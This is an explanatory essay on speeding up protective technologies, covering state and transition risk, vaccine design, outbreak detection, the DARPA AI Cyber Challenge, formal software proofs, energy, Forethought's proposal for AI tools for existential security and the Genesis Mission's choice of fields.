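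Speed does not reduce every risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), distinguish state risk, which comes from living with existing technology, from transition risk, which comes from advanced experiments. If each experiment is equally risky whenever it happens, running it earlier does not change the total transition risk. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* makes this point with Bostrom's image of inventions as balls in an urn, where drawing faster does not change the chance that a ball is black (catastrophic). But if running more experiments at once makes each of them riskier, speed increases the total.

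A simplified formula shows how the two risks combine when they are small:

total risk = S/g + T × g

Here g is the speed of progress compared with today's, S is the total state risk at today's speed, and T is the total transition risk. The safest value of g is √(S/T). If S is 4% and T is 1%, doubling the speed cuts the total risk from 5% to 4%. If S is 1% and T is 4%, halving the speed makes the same cut. These values are only examples, because nobody has measured S or T. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised version of their paper, conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may easily be high, but they accept that sufficiently bad policy could reverse the benefit of speed.

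Their 2024 result is about speeding up all sectors equally, which AI is unlikely to do. Forethought, like Jones, expects the largest gains in fields that don't depend on slow experiments. It also expects political institutions to lag behind. This could favour attackers, since new vaccines have to pass trials that weapons don't. The case for growth in general is therefore little help in deciding whether to build a particular narrow tool.

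Slowing all research would also lead to earlier deaths. Clancy attributes about 0.19 years, or roughly ten weeks, of the annual rise in life expectancy to science. For eight billion people, losing a year of science would eventually mean about 1.5 billion fewer years of life, or some 21 million lifetimes. Slowing only the most dangerous research would sacrifice far fewer years of life.

### Vaccines and outbreak detection

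Vaccine design favours defenders, because a vaccine is of little use to most attackers. But design is rarely the slow step. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists released the virus's genome in January 2020, so a perfect design program would have saved at most two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later.

Better design could save more time before an outbreak, for example by producing a vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses. One computer-designed vaccine has already reached patients. South Korea approved SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine based on a protein particle from the University of Washington, in 2022. Its designers mostly used older, physics-based methods, and it arrived well after the leading vaccines.

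Models that predict how a virus will mutate favour defence less clearly than vaccines do. *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape* (Thadani et al., 2023) describes EVEscape, a narrow model trained on sequences available before 2020. It was about as accurate as laboratory experiments at anticipating the coronavirus's mutations. Vaccine makers could use such forecasts to prepare, but an attacker might also want to know which mutations help a virus evade immunity. The most sensitive of these models probably need managed access.

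Outbreak detection has a better balance of benefit and risk. Attackers gain almost nothing from a system that notices unusual illnesses, and health agencies can use it as soon as it works. If infections double every three days, a warning two weeks earlier reaches officials when there are about 1/25 as many cases. BlueDot, a Canadian company that uses AI to scan news and other data, alerted its clients to the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. But ProMED, a service in which human experts review reports, had published a notice the day before. The AI was fast but not clearly faster than people, and many governments did little with either warning for weeks. Sequencing more hospital samples and wastewater might help more than improving the algorithm, because it would provide new data to analyze.

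### Finding, repairing and preventing software flaws

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. Together the systems found 54 (77%) of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 (61%). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems in the final also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied repairs for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average.

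The systems in the contest combined language models with conventional tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until it fails, so they were not strictly narrow. The contest is therefore evidence for using general-purpose models on narrow tasks. Purely narrow tools would probably have repaired far fewer flaws.

Finding a flaw helps whoever finds it, so the balance between attackers and defenders depends on repair. In the final, the systems found 11 planted flaws that they did not repair. Teams released their systems publicly, so an attacker who ran them on the same code could presumably have found those 11 too, but the 43 repaired flaws would have been gone. Defenders can also scan a program before they release it, which an attacker usually can't. Repairs can arrive within days for software that updates automatically, but old hospital equipment and factory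 controllers may go years without an update. Funders who want to help defenders should therefore spend at least as much on repair and installation as on discovery.

Proving software correct favours defenders more strongly. If a proof rules out a whole class of flaws, even a cleverer attacker can't find one. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, matches its specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. In a later DARPA project, engineers used seL4 in an unmanned helicopter and gave professional hackers access to one part of its computer. The hackers could not reach the flight controls from there.

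AI systems that write proofs could make this work much cheaper. Engineers would still have to specify what a program should do and rewrite much of their old code, so widespread protection is probably years away. A proof also doesn't stop somebody from tricking an employee into revealing a password. Power grids, hospitals and DNA-synthesis companies would be sensible places to start, because failures in their software could harm many people.

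### Energy and materials

Clean energy is mainly a substitute technology, and it rarely gives attackers an advantage. Sandberg reports that the price of solar panels falls by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubles, so ten doublings would cut the price by about 89%. Much of this improvement comes from making and installing panels, so a narrow system that found a better solar material would speed up only part of it. Weather models can help sooner by predicting how much power wind and solar farms will produce the next day. Fusion would help later, if engineers can solve the problems that remain after plasma control.

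Materials research is harder to classify. A lighter battery improves both ambulances and military drones, and a better semiconductor can go into a medical scanner or an AI chip. Cheaper electricity also lowers the cost of running AI data centres. A funder could limit these effects by choosing a specific goal, such as storing solar power overnight, instead of paying for better materials in general.

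### Forethought's proposal

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought propose speeding up AI applications that would help people deal with catastrophic risks. Some would improve forecasting and judgement. Others would help rivals cooperate, for example by checking whether both sides are keeping a treaty. A third group would address particular dangers, for example by screening DNA orders or automating AI safety research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting training data for these uses, building software around existing models and setting aside computing power. They argue that even a small speed-up could be crucial if it meant a protective ability arrived before a dangerous one.

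Forethought's companion paper explains why decision-making tools might matter. If history had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Leaders would need to test their AI advisers before such a crisis, because they would have no time to learn the advisers' faults during it.

The proposal is speculative and includes little evidence on how much such tools would reduce risk. It also doesn't support narrow AI in particular, because negotiating and forecasting world events require broad knowledge. Better negotiation tools could help criminal gangs as well as peace negotiators. Applications such as DNA screening, which target particular dangers, are easier to build as narrow systems and easier to evaluate.

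### Predicting effects and paying for protection

Inventors and officials have often misjudged what a technology would do. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, or when the technology improves gradually. He considers general-purpose technologies especially hard to judge. Narrow systems have an advantage here, because a program that looks for unfamiliar viruses in sewage, for example, has far fewer possible uses than a language model.

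Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful technologies lie so close together "that it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought any separation would probably break down within a decade. Clancy replies that even a delay of several years could be valuable if AI is about to transform society. Von Neumann's objection is strongest against categories as broad as "biotechnology", which includes both vaccines and weapons, and much weaker when the choice is between DNA screening and research that makes viruses spread more easily.

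Money is a more persistent problem. Michael Nielsen (2024) describes the challenge as aligning a liberal society's values and institutions, especially the market, with differential technological development. Companies earn little from preventing a pandemic, just as they earn little from an antibiotic that doctors rarely use. Governments can change this by offering prizes, as DARPA did, or by promising to buy a product. They can also subsidise a technology, as many did with solar power when it was still too expensive to compete.

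### How the Genesis Mission chose its fields

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine federal data, supercomputers and AI models into a shared research platform. It also told the energy secretary to identify at least 20 challenges of national importance in fields including advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors.

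The order justifies the mission on grounds of scientific leadership, economic strength, energy supply and national security. The fields also suit the department, whose national laboratories already have supercomputers, nuclear facilities and large instruments. Rules govern who may use the platform and its data, but the order doesn't require officials to compare how much progress in each field would help attackers and defenders. It likens the mission to the Manhattan Project, which Sandberg considers a bad model for speeding up technology because it depended on an arms race and a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

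Comparing who gains from each field would have shown how they differ. Fusion could replace fossil fuels, while better semiconductors would speed up AI. Biotechnology includes some of the best defences and worst dangers. Quantum computers could eventually break most of today's encryption, but governments have already begun to put defence first. The American standards agency NIST published its first quantum-resistant encryption standards in August 2024, before anyone had built a quantum computer powerful enough to make them necessary. The Genesis Mission could do the same in biotechnology by funding DNA screening and outbreak detection before more powerful design tools.
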